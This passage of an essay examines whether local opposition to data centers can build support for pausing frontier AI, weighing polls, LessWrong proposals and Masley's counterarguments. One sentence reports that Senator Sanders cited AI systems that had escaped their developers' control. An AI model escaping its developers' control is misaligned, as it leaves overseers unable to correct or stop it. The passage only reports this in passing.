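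The trial measured people's immediate reactions to something they had read, but a pause movement would need them to stay involved after the local project was canceled. It is also unclear how well the results apply to Americans. Social Change Lab's appeal proposed experiments in both countries, but the LessWrong post says there is still no representative American study of what moves people to act on AI.

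The extinction argument can still be useful despite its low score. According to the same post, ControlAI's three-person team used it to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to publicly back AI safety measures. The argument may work better in briefings than in door-to-door canvassing.

The post argues that stories need somebody to rescue if they are to motivate people, and that there is nobody to rescue in an outcome where everyone dies. It compares PauseAI's London march of about 300 people with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that gathered more than 1,800 signatures and ended a data center project. The comparison is unfair to PauseAI because signing a petition takes much less effort than marching, and a town has the power to stop a building.

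The founder who wrote the post is betting that people who get involved over one harm will learn about others. For example, a parent worried about AI companions might learn why developers can't reliably make these systems safe. The precedent is Britain's Online Safety Act. The campaign for it gained force from the death of Molly Russell, a girl to whom Instagram had shown harmful content, but the law covers far more than that kind of content.

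This precedent fits data centers less well than AI companions. Russell's death and the Act both concerned how online platforms treat their users, so legislators could extend the same rules. A law about a data center's water use extends more naturally to other buildings that use a lot of water than to AI models. The founder concedes that the overlap between rules for everyday harms and rules for frontier AI is the least proven part of the argument.

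### The reasons opponents give

In April 2026, Gallup asked people to explain in their own words why they favored or opposed a data center in their area. Masley, who thinks the backlash is mostly about the buildings, relies heavily on the answers. Gallup put 14% of opponents in a category for negative views of AI and 13% in another for specific concerns about AI. One person could fall into both, so between 14% and 27% of opponents mentioned AI, and the rest gave only other reasons. Masley adds that very few wrote anything resembling the AI safety movement's concerns.

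He finds the same pattern in a July Fox News poll, where most voters chose an immediate effect of the buildings as their primary reason. In a Harvard and MIT poll covered by Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026), people worried less about electricity prices than about how such huge projects might change their communities. That concern differs from the usual account of the backlash, but it is still local.

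The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* asked an open-ended question, and opponents most often used the words "water", "resources" and "environment" in their answers. It also listed five factors, including AI development, and close to 80% of both supporters and opponents said they had considered all five. So AI rarely comes to mind first, but most people agree that it matters when a pollster brings it up. A pause volunteer at a data center meeting would be doing much the same thing, though people may also say yes to every item on a list because each sounds reasonable.

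Some opponents would apparently accept a data center with a different power supply. Global Strategy Group's June memo *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026) calls voters' views "deeply fluid" and finds them receptive to data centers that run on wind and solar power. Someone who opposed a data center because of what AI might do would have no reason to care where its electricity came from. But the pollsters were working for Climate Power, which promotes clean energy, and voters often become more favorable to a project when they hear something good about it.

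Masley himself misread a result of this kind. He wrote that support had jumped 31 points when voters learned that a data center would recycle its water. He withdrew the claim after a reader pointed out that 31% was the share of people who had become more favorable, which could mean a large change or a tiny one.

### Whether data centers stand in for AI

Masley's other main argument is about timing. Thubron's *71% of Americans now oppose data centers near their homes* reports that opposition to a nearby data center rose from 42% to 71% over nine months of Heatmap Pro polling. According to Masley, the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has barely changed since around ChatGPT's release. He thinks such steady concern is a poor explanation for the sudden rise in opposition, which he attributes to years of news stories about water and electricity, some of them misleading.

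Masley also doubts that people are using data centers to punish technology companies. Only 5% of Americans strongly disapprove of Google and 8% of Amazon, and Amazon's warehouses are among the more popular things to build. He admits that his conclusion is convenient for someone who spends his time correcting claims about data centers, and that he could be badly wrong.

The opposing view is that people oppose data centers as a way to act on a broader dislike of AI. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports a poll by the firm Milltown in which only 8% of opponents knew of a data center near their home, so few of them can have been reacting to noise from one nearby. However, they could have read about other people's noise and bills in the news, which is what Masley thinks happened.

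Another result from the same poll is harder for him to explain. Respondents favored a data center near their own home by 38% to 34%, but they favored a moratorium on new construction by 49% to 16%. If people objected only to having a data center nearby, more of them should oppose a local project than support a general halt. Part of the difference may come from the word "moratorium", because a temporary halt is easy to agree to.

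Masley reports two more findings that suggest that AI itself is a reason for opposition. Americans like AI data centers less than traditional ones, and a chip factory draws 11 points more opposition than an ordinary factory. He accepts that dislike of AI might be responsible, but notes that people may also know AI data centers tend to be much larger.

The timing argument also has a gap, because people could have been uneasy about AI for years without having anything to vote on or testify against until a developer came to their county. Steady worry could then produce a sudden rise in opposition. Unease about AI could also have made news coverage more persuasive, since people who already distrust AI have less reason to check an alarming story about water. Masley suggests something like this himself.

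For pause groups, it matters even more which worries about AI lie behind opposition to data centers. In a LessWrong discussion, one defender of the view that data centers stand in for AI ranked the public's main concerns as job losses, the power of technology billionaires and environmental damage, followed by AI art, chatbot companions, education, deepfakes and inaccuracy. The list did not include losing control of AI. So even if the stand-in view is right, most data center opponents might still have no interest in a pause on frontier training.

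Data center opponents may still be open to a pause. In a September 2026 poll, 63% of Americans said they feared AI could end humanity (Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 2026). If that figure and Gallup's 71% opposition are both accurate, at least 34% of adults (71 + 63 − 100) hold both views, which is nearly half of data center opponents. The fear is therefore common even among people who give other reasons for opposing a data center.

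But the calculation does not show that data center opponents fear extinction more than their neighbors do, so a pause group might recruit just as well at other large gatherings. The share of people who report fear also depends on the survey question. The LessWrong founder cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years.

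### Adding a clause about AI models

One LessWrong proposal suggested joining data center opponents, because they already had momentum, and asking for something in return, rather than waiting for residents to change their minds. It appeared during a Democratic primary in New York, while many AI safety supporters were working to elect Alex Bores to Congress. The author wanted Bores to win but pointed out that he would spend his first two years in the minority party.

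The author imagines a conversation about the clause on untested AI models in a county's data center ban, in which the commissioner objects that this is a matter for the state. The objection doesn't bother the author, who wants the companies to have to fight the clause because a public argument would make people think about what an untested model is. Since the clause is meant as publicity, the difficulty of enforcing it against a website matters less.

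The author would do the same with ballot measures, particularly in California, where voters decide many of them. A measure banning data centers could include a clause about frontier models, which would put the text in front of millions of people even if the measure lost. The author accepts that most voters might not notice the clause.

The proposal is weaker if voters do not notice the clause. They would not have learned anything about AI models, and politicians could fairly say that the public had voted on data centers. Local measures against data centers won almost everywhere in November 2026, so a similar measure with an extra clause would probably have won too, without showing much about support for the clause. California also limits each statewide initiative to a single subject, which would give companies an easy argument in court. And a group like PauseAI US, which tells its volunteers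 to state their real concerns frankly, could hardly rely on voters overlooking the clause.

A more open version would avoid most of these problems. Campaigners could put a separate, nonbinding question about AI models on the same ballot as a data center measure. Voters would judge it on its own, and comparing the two results would show how much of the opposition to data centers extends to AI.

The first commenter on the proposal accepted that a local ban helps residents because their complaints are local. But the commenter argued that the ban does nothing about a global danger if the data center moves elsewhere, and does harm if it moves somewhere with weaker laws. The commenter compared this to blocking a natural gas project, which can help or hurt the climate depending on what replaces the project.

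A defender of the proposal replied that local effects were only one of about seven concerns behind the opposition. The defender said people had focused on data centers because they had the most power there, and that they were doing better than the AI safety community, which should join them. The first commenter asked what the seven concerns were and listed the usual ones: water, energy prices, noise, air pollution, appearance, climate and jobs. The first five are mostly local.

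The commenter saw many people who dislike AI in general and many who oppose data center construction, but thought the two groups overlapped less than the defender believed. The commenter also warned that a town that bans a data center loses tax revenue and some of its influence over how companies run data centers.

### Whether a moratorium uses up the demand for action

Data center campaigns could also make a pause less likely. Masley fears that voters would see a candidate who wants to ban data centers as tougher on AI than one who wants heavy regulation of AI companies to prevent catastrophe. A politician who had backed a data center moratorium could then claim to have done something about AI, and a later bill to regulate frontier models would seem unnecessary. Masley is very unsure about this, and accepts that the public might get both a moratorium and regulation.

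The Milltown poll makes his worry plausible, because it found three times as many supporters of a moratorium as opponents. That makes a moratorium attractive to politicians, and a governor can impose one without understanding how AI training works.

Senator Sanders is the best-known counterexample. By Masley's reasoning, he had little reason to go further after announcing the Moratorium Act in March 2026, because he already had credit for the toughest available position. But in September he and Casar announced the superintelligence ban, which goes much further by restricting AI models directly.

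Sanders is a weak test, though. He was already quoting warnings about extinction in March, so data centers were never his only concern. His first bill had not passed, so nobody could say Congress had dealt with the problem. In September he justified the new bill mainly by citing AI systems that had escaped their developers' control, so those incidents may have influenced him more than the data center campaign did. His example shows that a politician who backs a moratorium can still ask for more, but not that the moratorium helped persuade him to.

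Food & Water Watch followed a similar path, from calling for a national data center moratorium in October 2025 to calling for limits on advanced AI itself in November 2026. Its shift is better evidence than Sanders's that data center campaigns build support for a pause, because the group began with concerns about water and energy. But both are leaders that follow AI policy closely, while Masley's worry is mostly about voters and ordinary legislators. A fairer test would be to check how many of the Moratorium Act's nine original House cosponsors have also backed the superintelligence ban.

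An experiment offers some reassurance on the reverse question, whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from present harms, as critics used to argue. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes how researchers showed more than 10,000 people different stories about AI. Stories about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms, as the LessWrong founder also reports, so people can evidently worry about both. But legislators have limited time and political capital, and a study of people's worries can't show whether legislators would pass a second AI bill.

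Masley also argues that many people who call AI an environmental disaster think it is useless, and that the two ideas support each other. It is hard to believe both that a chatbot's answer is a waste of electricity and that the same system is becoming dangerously capable. If campaigns teach residents that data centers exist to produce worthless text and pictures, volunteers will have a harder time convincing them that superintelligence is a danger. Masley gives no polling on how many data center opponents think AI is useless. Some clearly do not, since a person can resent a data center because AI might be good enough to take their job.

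### What study would settle it

The most direct study would follow the same people before, during and after a data center fight. Developers often consider several counties, so researchers could compare residents of the county a developer chose with residents of the runner-up. They would ask about a pause in AI development without mentioning data centers, because many people might otherwise confuse it with a moratorium on data center construction. Because companies often keep their plans secret until late, researchers would also have to start early, with a large panel spread over many counties.

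Such a study would have to be much larger than Social Change Lab's. Suppose about half of people support a pause and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.03² ≈ 4,400.

The real number would be higher, because neighbors influence one another and some people drop out.

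A different experiment would be more useful to pause groups, because they can choose which meetings to attend but not where developers build. A group could list data center campaigns willing to host a speaker and send volunteers to a random half. Six months later, researchers would ask members of all the campaigns whether they supported a pause and whether they had done anything about it, such as calling a member of Congress. If support rose only where volunteers had spoken, attending would be worthwhile even if blocking data centers does not slow AI. If it rose equally everywhere, the visits would have made no difference. Pause groups would have the most reason to stay away if support fell where volunteers had spoken, or if campaign members began to see the speakers as a distraction.

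A survey would be enough to test the crowding-out worry. Researchers could tell a random half of voters that their senator had backed a data center moratorium, then ask all the voters how much they wanted the senator to regulate AI models. If Masley is right, the voters who had heard about the moratorium would want less regulation. The survey would be fairly cheap, since Social Change Lab asked for only $52,750 for its whole project, including interviews and historical research.
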